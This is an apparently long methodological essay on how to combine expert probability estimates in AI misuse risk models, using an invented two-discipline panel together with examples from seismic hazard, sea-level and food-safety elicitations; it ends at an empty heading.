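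The criteria for joining a panel don't always identify each expert's discipline. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, people qualified with two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory, think tank or government agency, or with three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. These are reasonable tests of expertise on AI risk, but a programmer and a lawyer could both pass them.

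There are several alternatives to job titles:

- Wilson and colleagues would rather group experts by their reasons, where the organisers have collected them. They used professions for the dams because the reasons weren't available.
- Hartley and French use a clustering algorithm, which puts experts together according to patterns in what they say.
- *Probability aggregation in time-series* uses forecasters' own ratings of their expertise.

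Grouping experts by their reasons rather than their discipline is attractive because shared reasoning makes colleagues' mistakes overlap. A biologist and a programmer who both rely on the same published trial are probably closer to one expert than to two. But if three domain scientists agree with the machine learning experts for the same reasons, this method puts them all in one group, and the weights then balance two arguments instead of two disciplines. The modeller also has to judge which argument each expert was making. The grouping may be circular if whoever sorts the experts has seen their estimates, since experts with similar answers will look as if they had similar reasons.

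People who know both fields are the hardest to place. A modeller could split their weight equally between the two groups, which yields 9.4% on the invented panel with its one computational biologist. Putting them in a third group would give a third of the total weight to what may be a single person. Neither option gives them credit for not having to guess about either field.

### Asking each profession about its own steps

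A modeller who can't find people with both kinds of knowledge can try to avoid the guessing by giving each discipline a weight of 1 on the step it knows and 0 on the other. On the invented panel, the machine learning experts' 0.5 for step 1 is a judgement about AI, and the domain scientists' 0.1 for step 2 is a judgement about laboratories or networks. Using only these two answers gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

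Builders of decision support systems in other fields have given each discipline its own weight. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes a system in which each panel is responsible for one part of the problem and defers to the other panels on the rest. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (2018) sets out the mathematics, in which each panel states beliefs only about its own part, conditional on specified facts about the other parts.

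*Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) adds the practical argument that a single model covering everything would soon be out of date, because panels keep revising their parts as the science and the data change. Keeping the parts separate is therefore an advantage for AI risk estimates. If a developer released a stronger system and the machine learning experts raised step 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, the modeller could update the total from 5% to 8% without consulting the domain scientists again.

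That update is only valid if the condition in step 2, that the attacker has usable guidance, means the same thing to both panels. Suppose the machine learning experts count a general outline as usable, while the domain scientists picture detailed help. The machine learning experts might see a 0.2 chance of detailed help and a 0.3 chance of an outline only. If an attacker with only an outline has a 0.01 chance of success, the total is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 2.3%, less than half of the 5% that comes from multiplying 0.5 by 0.1. Neither panel made a mistake about its own field. An expert who answers both questions can at least use the same meaning for both.

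Murray and colleagues take the opposite approach for a similar reason. In SaferAI's method, the same experts estimate every factor in a risk model, because estimating one often helps with the others. An expert who has just thought hard about how attackers get in can better estimate how long they will remain undetected.

Machine learning experts also know something about step 2, because how often a guided attacker succeeds depends partly on how well the AI system helps when something goes wrong. A modeller could allow for this with partial weights. If each discipline has 80% of the influence on the step it knows best and 20% on the other, step 1 comes to 0.42, step 2 to 0.16 and the total to 6.7%. But the 80% is a guess, and a ten-step chain with two professions would require the modeller to make and defend ten such guesses.

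### Multiplying first or averaging first

Weighting by step forces the modeller to combine the disciplines one step at a time, before multiplying. An equal share for each discipline can work either way, and the two orders give different results:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each discipline answers only for the step it knows | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 0.3 | 0.25 | 7.5% |
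| Multiply within each discipline, then average | | | 10.5% |

The difference comes from which answers end up together. There are four ways to pair a step 1 estimate with a step 2 estimate:

- Both from the machine learning experts: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%
- Step 1 from the machine learning experts and step 2 from the domain scientists: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%
- Step 1 from the domain scientists and step 2 from the machine learning experts: 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%
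- Both from the domain scientists: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Averaging the estimates for each step before multiplying gives 7.5%, the average of all four products. Multiplying first and then averaging uses only the two products that somebody on the panel believes, 20% and 1%, and gives 10.5%. Weighting by step gives 5%, an overall figure that nobody on the panel believes, although the estimate for each step comes from the people best placed to know.

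In general,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

where the covariance measures whether the discipline that is higher on one step is also higher on the other. Here it is 0.03, exactly the gap between 7.5% and 10.5%. If each discipline had been higher on one step and lower on the other, the covariance would have been negative and averaging first would have given the larger number.

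The gap grows with the length of the chain. If one group's estimate is 1.5 times the other's at each of ten steps, multiplying first and then averaging gives a figure 3.1 times as high as averaging each step first. Logarithmic pools are much less sensitive to the order. With equal weights, pooling the overall answers gives 4.8%, and pooling each step and then multiplying gives 5.3%.

The right order depends on why the disciplines differ. If a discipline gives higher estimates on every step because its experts think AI systems are more capable, the modeller should keep its answers together by multiplying them before averaging across disciplines. If its errors on different steps are unrelated, averaging each step first does no harm and lets some of the errors cancel.

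The first explanation is more plausible for steps where AI does much of the work. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Most current risk models nonetheless assume their parameters are independent. Modelling the dependencies properly is laborious, since the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

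Averaging each step first also discards the uncertainty. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) criticises the common practice of joining the parts of a large system by passing only averages from one part to the next. On the invented panel, the average of 0.3 for step 1 hides the fact that one group said 0.5 and the other 0.1, and later steps can't recover this. The modeller can keep the information by drawing one group at random for each run of the simulation and using that group's answers for every step.

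Weighting by step has an advantage when the panels for steps 1 and 2 have different members and different evidence, because their errors are less likely to be correlated than one person's errors on both steps. Multiplying the two panels' averages is then a fair approximation, as long as both panels mean the same thing by "usable guidance".

### Where the division of steps breaks down

Some factors in a risk model fall outside the expertise of both machine learning researchers and virologists. The number of groups that will attempt an attack depends on criminals' or terrorists' motives, money and fear of getting caught, which criminologists and intelligence analysts study. The size of the harm may be a question for epidemiologists, economists or insurers.

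These are also the factors on which the experts in the ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, disagreed most. All nine came from cybersecurity, so the disagreement wasn't between professions. The researchers think it partly reflects real uncertainty about what success on an advanced benchmark means for actual attacks.

Weighting by step does not resolve disagreements about such factors. Suppose the invented panel must also estimate the number of attempts in a year, and the machine learning experts say 50 while the domain scientists say 5. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 2.5 a year on one estimate and 0.25 on the other. The modeller has settled a factor-of-twenty disagreement about the chance of success, but still faces a factor-of-ten disagreement about the number of attempts, which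 neither discipline is especially qualified to settle. Recruiting a third profession for these questions is the obvious answer, though it adds to the cost. Where incident records exist, as they do for ransomware, they may be a better starting point than either group's estimates.

More basically, the disciplines have to agree on what the steps are. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* calls this structural consensus. All the experts have to agree on how the parts of the problem relate and how events could unfold, even though each panel fills in only its own part. Without that agreement, the modeller can't assign the steps to panels.

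Both groups on the invented panel accepted the same two steps, but real experts might not. A domain scientist may think that an attacker's chance of success depends mostly on years of practice, so guidance hardly matters and step 1 is irrelevant. A machine learning expert may think that an AI system will increasingly do the work itself, which would make the attacker's skill irrelevant. These two people disagree about how to break down the risk, so having each estimate the step they know best won't bring them closer.

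## Treating the two groups as rival models

Experts who break a risk down differently have different accounts of how the harm comes about. A modeller could treat each group's numbers as the output of a separate model and ask how likely each model is to be right. This is model uncertainty, which differs from uncertainty about a number within one account.

Statisticians often handle it with Bayesian model averaging. Each model gives its own probability of the event, and its weight w is the probability that it is the right model:

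P(success) = w₁ × P(success, given model 1) + w₂ × P(success, given model 2)

Weighting the two models equally gives 10.5% on the invented panel, the same as a linear pool that gives each discipline an equal share, because both use the same formula. In the linear pool, a weight is a discipline's share of influence, which a modeller might set to be fair. Here, though, it is a degree of belief in a model, so a relevant experiment should change it, but a ninth domain scientist who repeats the other eight's reasoning shouldn't.

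The usual alternative is to pick one model. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues warn in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts who then proceed as if that model had generated the data become overconfident and make riskier decisions than they think. A modeller who judged virologists more credible than programmers and dropped the latter would be making the same mistake.

Model averaging also addresses David Keith's objection that it may make no sense to average the judgments of people who hold different theories. It keeps the theories separate and averages only their predictions. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has can still estimate the patient's chance of recovery.

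### Logic trees

Earthquake engineers have worked this way for decades. They need to know how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level, but they have only a few centuries of records and several incompatible theories. They use a method called the logic tree. *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for the earthquake hazard program OpenQuake, traces the method to a 1984 proposal. Each fork is a choice between models or parameter values, and the weights on its branches add up to one. A path from the root to a tip is a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. OpenQuake can calculate the hazard for every path or sample paths by drawing one branch at each fork.

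A fork can apply to just one of the models. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives an example with two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4. One assumes a standard statistical law for the sizes of earthquakes, and its branch forks again on the value of a constant in that law. The other is based on faults and has no such constant. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) does the same for electricity grids. It gives a weight of 0.60 to a physics-based model and 0.40 to an analytical model kept as an independent check. Only the analytical model needs a correction for bias.

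A logic tree lets the two groups break an attack into different steps, whereas weighting by step requires them to agree on the steps. The domain scientists' branch could include a step for acquiring laboratory skill, and the machine learning experts' branch could replace it with a step in which the AI system does the work. The groups only need to agree on what counts as a successful attack.

### Drawing the group once per run

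At the first fork, each run of the simulation picks one of the invented panel's two groups at random and uses that group's answers for every step. The average across runs is 10.5%, the same as when the modeller multiplies each group's answers before averaging. If each run instead picks a group again at every step, all four pairings of the groups' answers come up equally often, and the average is 7.5%, the same as when the modeller averages the groups' answers at each step before multiplying.

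Three points may seem minor, but the gap widens quickly. Suppose the chain gets longer by repeating the same two steps with the same answers:

| Steps in the chain | Group drawn once per run | Group drawn afresh at each step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 7.5% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.40% | 0.042% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 0.00024% | 67 |

If each run draws one group and uses its answers throughout, the average can't fall below half of the more worried group's figure, because that group supplies half the runs. Drawing a group again at each of the ten steps means the more worried group supplies all ten answers in only one run out of 1,024.

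Nuclear engineers call a closely related effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. A plant may have several identical valves whose failure rates are all estimated from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it's too low for all of them. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that a model which ignores this correlation will underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. He also reports that the effect on total risk in past plant studies was very small, partly because many different kinds of failure contribute to a reactor's risk. An attack chain has less of this protection, because its overall probability is a single product and one belief about AI may have influenced most of the factors.

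The spread of results matters as much as the mean. Half the runs exceed a 10% chance of success with one draw per run, but only a quarter do with a fresh draw at each step. A regulator concerned with that threshold would therefore find twice as many runs above it with the first method, from the same expert estimates.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), use biased coins to show why the spread of estimates matters. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If somebody randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if one unknown boy tosses one unknown coin over and over, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, and never 54%. Seismologists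 are in the second situation, because the correct model of the ground under a city doesn't change from year to year. Marzocchi and his co-authors conclude that the whole distribution is more informative than the mean. Others in their field maintain that the hazard is simply the mean.

A modeller of AI misuse is in the same position as someone repeatedly flipping a coin of unknown bias. For a single attempt, 10.5% is the right figure for someone who gives the two groups equal weight. For ten independent attempts, using 10.5% as the chance each time implies a 67% chance of at least one success and a 1.5% chance of four or more. If one group is right about every attempt and the modeller doesn't know which, those chances are 49% and 6%. The expected number of successes is 1.05 either way, but treating the groups as rival models makes both no successes and four or more successes more likely.

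### The case for several AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop was moving towards a consensus that the field will need several risk models, and that this is an advantage. One reason is that different questions need different models. Someone checking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, whereas someone choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately represents the causes each safeguard would affect.

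To handle uncertainty, they suggest maintaining models with different structural assumptions and comparing or averaging the results, and they cite Bayesian model averaging in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. Agreement among the models raises confidence in the estimate, and disagreement shows the modeller which assumptions matter most.

The same safeguard may also work better under both models, even when their estimates of harm are very different. Suppose one safeguard limits the probability of step 1 to 0.1 and a second limits the probability of step 2 to 0.05. The machine learning experts' overall estimate falls from 20% to 4% with the first safeguard and to 2.5% with the second. The domain scientists' estimate stays at 1% with the first and falls to 0.5% with the second. The second safeguard leaves less risk under both models, so anyone choosing between the two safeguards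 doesn't need to resolve the twentyfold disagreement.

Jackson and colleagues write about rival model structures, and applying their argument to two professions requires assuming that the members of each profession share one account. If three of the eight domain scientists accept the machine learning experts' account, they belong on that account's branch. Agreement between models is less reassuring when the models share assumptions or data, and Marzocchi and colleagues say that the weights should allow for such correlation.

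The comparison with weather forecasting is the weakest part of the case. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, so the weights they give those models reflect a measured record. Nobody has such a record for AI-enabled attacks, as the workshop paper acknowledges in its discussion of validation.

### Letting evidence move the weights

Weights that are degrees of belief should change when relevant evidence arrives. Suppose researchers test step 2 by giving 20 volunteers usable guidance for a harmless version of the task, and 3 succeed. If the true chance of success is p, the probability of that result is

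P(3 of 20) = 1,140 × p³ × (1 − p)¹⁷

The probability of the trial's result is 1.2% if the machine learning experts' 0.4 is right and 19.0% if the domain scientists' 0.1 is right, a ratio of about 15 to 1 in the domain scientists' favor. As *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) explains, a model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the data. The weight on the machine learning group therefore falls from 50% to 6%, and the estimate becomes 0.06 × 20% + 0.94 × 1%, or about 2.2%, which is about a fifth of what it was before this one small trial.

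Updating the weights also fixes a problem with the linear pool. When the weights stayed fixed, the estimate after the same laboratory result was 19.3% if updating came before pooling and 24.0% if it came after. The machine learning experts had given the result a higher probability because they thought success more likely, so their total weight should rise from 33% to 44%. With that change, the estimate is 24.0% in either order.

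Published proposals for AI risk models already use Bayesian updating, though mainly to revise the numbers inside one model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as prior beliefs and combining them with limited data, such as the results of a new evaluation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. A modeller could add a variable for which group's account is right and have every disputed step depend on it. Each run of the network would draw one group's account, and new data on any step would update the weights on the two groups.

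How far the weights move will depend on the field. Biology lacks the decades of incident data that Anterola and colleagues point to in cybersecurity, so the weights there would have to shift mostly in response to experiments, and a trial like the 2025 laboratory study costs far more than a questionnaire.

Using a trial result to set the weights counts it twice if the experts already knew it when they gave their estimates. Volunteers doing a harmless task are also only a stand-in for real attackers. A modeller who considers the trial half as informative as it looks could count the 20 volunteers as 10, with the same success rate. The machine learning group's weight would then be 20% and the estimate 4.9%, more than double the 2.2% from counting all 20.

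### Figures that are too exact

The calculation above assumes that the value for step 2 is either 0.4 or 0.1, which nobody on a real panel would accept. The trial's success rate was 15%, which neither group had predicted.

A larger trial makes the result absurd. Suppose 40 of 200 volunteers succeed. The odds are then about 12,000 to 1 in favour of the domain scientists, and the overall estimate is 1%. If 50 succeed, the odds are about 4,900 to 1 in favour of the machine learning experts, and the estimate is 20%. Ten more successes multiply the estimate by twenty, although the success rate rises only from 20% to 25%.

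The remedy is to give each group a range for step 2. Suppose the two groups' views are beta distributions, with the machine learning experts' as informative as having seen 4 successes in 10 tries and the domain scientists' as informative as having seen 1 in 10. The starting overall estimate is still 10.5%. After 3 successes in the small trial, the weight on the machine learning group is 33% instead of 6%, because their range makes a rate of 15% less improbable. The trial also changes the estimates for step 2 to 0.23 for the machine learning experts and 0.13 for the domain scientists. The overall estimate is then 4.7%.

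Using ranges also removes the absurd jump. The estimate is 6.0% with 40 successes out of 200 and 9.4% with 50. Both groups end up close to the measured rate for step 2, so most of their remaining disagreement is about step 1, which the trial didn't test.

The width of the ranges now matters a great deal, since exact figures gave 2.2% for the same small trial. Ideally the experts would supply the ranges, but they tend to make them too narrow, and a modeller who takes them at face value will move the weights too fast.

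### Evidence about one step and belief about another

The small trial tested only what happens after the attacker has usable guidance, not whether the AI system provides it (step 1). The average for step 1 still fell from 0.30 to 0.12, using exact figures, because a single weight covers both steps.

Whether this is fair depends on why the machine learning experts gave 0.4 for step 2. If they believed that current AI systems can make up for inexperience, that belief would affect both of their answers, so a poor result on step 2 is a reason to doubt their figure for step 1. If they knew AI well and simply guessed about laboratories, the trial has shown that their guess was wrong, and they should keep their standing on AI.

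A modeller can split the models by step, giving each step its own fork and its own weights, so that the trial moves only the weights on step 2. There are also intermediate versions, in which the same group is right about both steps most of the time but not always. The table uses exact figures and the trial with 3 successes in 20:

| How often the same group is right about both steps | Before the trial | After the trial |
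|---|---|---|
| Always | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| 80% of the time | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% of the time (separate weights for each step) | 7.5% | 3.5% |

Linking the steps as tightly as possible gives the highest estimate before the trial and the lowest after it. Keeping each group's answers together preserves the high-risk combination of 0.5 and 0.4, which raises the average, but it also means that evidence against either number lowers confidence in both. Tight linking is therefore neither cautious nor incautious in general, and a modeller should choose how tightly to link the steps based on the experts' stated reasons, before seeing any trial results.

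### When both accounts are wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. In the M-open case, every listed model may be wrong, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that scientific discovery is generally like that. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that in the M-open case, as data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the single model closest to the truth, even if that model is far from it.

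The trial with 50 successes in 200 shows the danger. With exact figures, the machine learning group gets 99.98% of the weight. But that group expected about 80 successes, and 50 is more than four standard deviations below that. The domain scientists' prediction of 20 fits even worse. A reader who saw only the weights would think the trial had confirmed the machine learning experts' account, when it had practically ruled out both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends checking each model directly against the data, by asking whether it would often produce results like the real ones.

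In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) defends model weights. He accepts that models are never true and interprets a weight as the probability that a model is better than the others considered. This makes the weights coherent again, but it doesn't make the risk estimate reliable, because the better of two models can still be badly wrong.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the statistician E. I. George, who argues that averaging models is better than picking one even when every model on the list is wrong, because a mixture can approximate models outside the list. For example, if the machine learning group's estimate is 0.4 and the domain scientists' is 0.1, a mixture with a third of the weight on the machine learning group can represent a success rate of 0.2. But Bayes' theorem won't keep the weights there as data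 accumulate, so George's argument is most useful when data are scarce, as is largely the case for AI misuse.

*Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) instead adds a "trust function", which lowers confidence in a model according to how far its structure probably departs from physical reality. Estimating that departure requires something to compare the model with, and biosecurity modellers, unlike earthquake scientists, mostly don't have this.

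The reply that transfers best to AI risk is to hold back some weight for an unlisted model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, derive it from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound:

P(X) = P(X, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X, given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The reserve matters less when the estimate is moderate, but the chains in AI risk models can produce very small numbers.

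On the invented panel, suppose each group gets 45% of the weight and the remaining 10% is held in reserve for an unlisted account, in which any success rate is equally likely at each step. The starting estimate then rises from 10.5% to 12%. After the trial with 3 successes in 20, the reserve's weight falls to 5% and the estimate is 2.5%, so the reserve makes little difference. After 50 successes in 200, its weight rises above 99%. The modeller can therefore treat a sharp rise in this weight as a sign that neither group's exact figures fit the results.

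The size of the reserve is a judgement, but evidence can constrain it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny of the best ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. They also show that a second, independent argument shrinks the reserve, since both arguments would have to fail. Two professions that reached similar figures by separate routes would therefore justify a smaller reserve than two that relied on the same published study.

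### Who sets the starting weights

Equal weights were an assumption, and when a panel has little evidence, the starting weights largely determine the answer. Earthquake studies get their weights from experts. Zanetti describes the procedure in an influential 1997 report by a US committee. The procedure separates the scientists who propose models from the experts who evaluate them, although one person can do both. An integrator then turns the evaluations into weights and takes responsibility for the result. The experts need not all believe the final distribution, so long as they agree that it represents the group or the wider scientific community.

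For an AI risk panel, the machine learning experts and domain scientists would be the proponents, and people who know both fields would be the natural evaluators. If there are too few of them, the panel has to evaluate its own models, and the result again depends on how many seats each profession has. Suppose every member of the invented panel gives 80% weight to their own profession's account. Averaged over the four machine learning experts and eight domain scientists, the weight on the machine learning account is 40%, and the estimate is 8.6%. If the numbers of seats were reversed, the weight would be 60% and the estimate 12.4%. This range is narrower than the 7.3% to 13.7% from pooling the answers with equal weight per person, but it also comes from the difference in seats.

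Zanetti objects that precise weights imply more knowledge than anyone has. Someone who can't give a precise probability of an earthquake will probably find it no easier to give one for a theory of earthquakes being correct. He would instead ask experts to state probability ranges and rank their confidence in each, with more confidence in wider ranges.

Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, average models in the usual way but use a range of starting weights instead of a single set. Their method classifies cases, but does not choose a single class when the most probable one depends on the starting weights. In those cases, ordinary model averaging did little better than random guessing.

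The same check can be applied to the invented panel by varying the starting weight on the machine learning group from 20% to 80%. Before the trial, the estimate ranges from 4.8% to 16.2%, so a modeller can't say whether the risk is above 10%. After 3 successes in 20, again using exact figures, the range is 1.3% to 4.9%, so the estimate is below 10% for all of these starting weights.

The choice of weights may matter less than the choice of models. *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012) reports that the weights influenced the hazard less than the selection of equations for ground shaking did. On the invented panel, moving the machine learning group's weight from 40% to 60% raises the estimate from 8.6% to 12.4%. Adding a third account that puts success at 60% raises the equally weighted estimate from 10.5% to 27%. Before arguing over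 weights, a modeller should therefore ask the experts how they think an attack would unfold, and look for accounts that neither profession has put forward.

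## Reporting each group's estimate separately

Equal weights, discipline weights and rival models all produce a single figure. Some analysts would instead run the risk model once with each group's answers and publish the two results side by side. The case for doing so draws heavily on a 1996 dispute about sea levels, in which many of the arguments on both sides had already appeared.

### One sceptic in eight

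In the early 1990s, coastal engineers had low, medium and high projections of sea level rise but no probabilities for them. Titus and Narayanan set out to supply them in *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*. They asked twenty climate and ice researchers for ranges on the parts of the problem each knew best. They also invited people whose views recent assessments had left out, namely climatologists who expected hardly any warming and glaciologists who thought the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse.

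Seven of the eight climate reviewers thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The eighth, a greenhouse sceptic named Balling, suggested 0 to 0.7°C. Titus and Narayanan gave all reviewers equal weight and took the climate assumptions for each run of their simulation from a single climate reviewer, so about one run in eight used Balling's. Overall, they found a 50% chance that climate change would raise sea level by more than 34 cm by 2100, and a 1% chance of a rise of more than a metre.

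An equal-weight average treats the share of experts who hold a view as the chance that the view is right. It gave Balling's view a one-in-eight chance because the organisers had recruited eight climatologists and only he held that view. If they had added another climatologist who agreed with him, the chance would have been two in nine, or 22%.

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, explains why the head count carries so little information. He writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that organisers should choose people who cover all the major perspectives in the field. They don't usually choose experts to represent a population, as a pollster would. A panel chosen to cover the main perspectives may have one sceptic in eight when only one in fifty climatologists is a sceptic. Even the true share would only show how popular the view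 was.

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, a comment in the same journal issue as the sea-level study, Keith (1996) concluded that analysts who find it difficult to combine their experts' judgments should take this as a warning and look for a different kind of policy analysis rather than a better formula.

Keith blamed the difficulty on how analysts framed the problem. Too much climate analysis, he wrote, amounts to preparing tools for a "benevolent world dictator" to weigh costs and benefits. Such a dictator would want a calculation running from emissions to total damage, which needs a number at every step, so somebody has to combine the experts' estimates. No such dictator exists, and Keith thought the framing also led analysts to leave out important features of the problem, such as its unevenness. He expected less ambitious analyses to give more robust results and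 depend less on combining opinions.

A risk model that estimates annual damage from an AI system's abilities covers every step in between, but the people who might use it have narrower decisions to make. For example, a hospital choosing whether to keep offline backups mainly needs to know how ransomware spreads and what it locks. Machine learning experts and security specialists may well agree about that even when their estimates of total annual damage differ widely.

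### When combining does no harm

Morgan generally thinks it is better to show the range of expert judgement than to combine it, though he doesn't rule out combining in every case. He points out that if the experts have very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem when estimating how many deaths fine-particle air pollution causes. In 2002, a National Academy of Sciences panel questioned whether the margins of error in published studies captured all the uncertainty in such estimates, so the agency turned to expert elicitation. In the peer review of its pilot study, EPA (2004) asked the reviewers how to combine curves of different forms from different experts. One expert might believe that deaths rise in a straight line with pollution, and another that there is no effect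 below a certain level. Averaging those two curves gives a bent line that neither expert drew. The agency then ran a larger study of twelve experts, *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), solely to describe the uncertainty in its estimates of the benefits of cleaner air.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009) suggests checking how much the experts' distributions overlap. If they overlap a good deal, the choice of weights and combining method makes little difference. If they hardly overlap, for instance because the field has strongly differing schools of thought, it is often best to analyze each school separately rather than combine them. The results then show the differences "instead of papering them over".

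In SaferAI's pilot, the linear and logarithmic pools gave almost the same results. On the invented panel, where the groups don't overlap, the pooling rules gave results ranging from 1% to 10.5%.

These recommendations are less independent than they look, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected sources. Morgan was the lead author of the 2009 guidance, Keith was a contributing author, and Keith had thanked Morgan for comments on his 1996 article. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, gives similar advice in another field. It treats large differences between experts as a possible sign of schools of thought, which analysts may do best to examine separately.

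### Running the model once for each group

The modeller sorts the experts into groups, summarises each group's answers to every question, and runs the risk model once per group. The modeller then checks whether the results would lead to different decisions. The answers within each group still need to be combined, but if they are close together, the method of combining them will hardly matter.

The groups' estimates have to stay separate until the end of the analysis. Morgan's firmest rule is never to combine experts' distributions when they are inputs to a non-linear model, meaning one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs. Almost any model of an attack is non-linear because it multiplies uncertain quantities together, and limits on the response add to the non-linearity.

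Suppose the machine learning experts on the invented panel expect 50 attempts a year and the domain scientists expect 5. Emergency responders can contain up to four successful attacks a year, at a cost of $1 million each. Every successful attack beyond the fourth costs $10 million because no responders are free to contain it. For simplicity, the model treats the expected number of attacks as the number that happens.

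| | Machine learning experts | Domain scientists | Average of the two groups' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Damage a year | $64 million | $0.05 million | $2.9 million |

In the last column, the responders always cope. The domain scientists would call its damage figure far too high, and the machine learning experts would say it leaves out the main danger, which is that the responders will be overwhelmed. Averaging the two groups' damage figures gives $32 million, eleven times the figure in that column.

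If a safeguard would halve the number of successful attacks, it would save $50 million a year by the machine learning experts' estimates and $25,000 by the domain scientists'. It is therefore worth buying by either group's estimates if it costs less than $25,000 a year, and by neither group's if it costs more than $50 million. The decision depends on which group is right only if the cost is between those two amounts.

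Titus and Narayanan describe a real calculation of this sort. Planners in Charleston, South Carolina, could install larger drainage pipes to prepare for sea level rise. An earlier study had found that the larger pipes were worth the cost if the chance of a one-foot rise within 40 years was above 30%. If one group of experts had said 40% and another 80%, the planners could have bought the pipes without resolving the disagreement.

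Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues propose for modelling cyber threats, suit this approach. *This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on risk assessment, notes that such a network can express only one expert's judgement at a time. A modeller can fill in the same network twice, once for each group.

Running the model separately for each group requires a full set of answers from each. Most of the sea-level reviewers gave opinions only on the parts they had studied, so their answers could be combined in about two hundred ways, each giving a different forecast. An AI risk model with ten steps and two rival answers to each would have 1,024 combinations. To get just two runs, the modeller has to ask everyone about every step, so the runs will include domain scientists' guesses about AI and machine learning experts' guesses about laboratories. The modeller can add a third run that takes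 each step's answer from the discipline that knows it, which gives 5% on the invented panel. Readers can then see how much of the gap comes from people answering outside their field.

### A food regulator's two curves

The European Food Safety Authority published both a range and an average when it reassessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in some food packaging. Its experts judged the chemical's effects in clusters of related harms. Each expert's answers for a cluster became a curve of cumulative probability by dose. The experts could answer with ranges, so every curve had a lower and an upper edge.

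*Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, the authority's assessment, describes two ways in which it combined these curves:

- **Enveloping.** At each dose, the assessors took the lowest and the highest probability that any expert's curve allowed. The result is a band that contains everyone's opinion.
- **Unweighted averaging.** At each dose, they took the plain mean of the experts' probabilities, once for the lower edges and once for the upper edges. This also gives a band, but a narrower one, because it reflects the experts' own ranges and not the distance between experts.

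On the invented panel, the envelope for the overall probability is 1% to 20%, and the average is 7.3%. One advantage of the envelope is that, unlike the average, it would be the same with eight machine learning experts and four domain scientists. But a single careless answer can stretch it. If one person misread the question and said 60%, the envelope would run from 1% to 60%.

The envelope also hides the split between experts, because it merges their disagreement with the uncertainty each of them states. A panel whose members all say "somewhere between 1% and 20%" produces the same envelope as one in which a third say 20% and the rest say 1%, even though everyone on the first panel is unsure and everyone on the second is sure, so some of the second must be wrong. To show the difference, a modeller would have to draw one envelope per discipline.

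### What readers do with two figures

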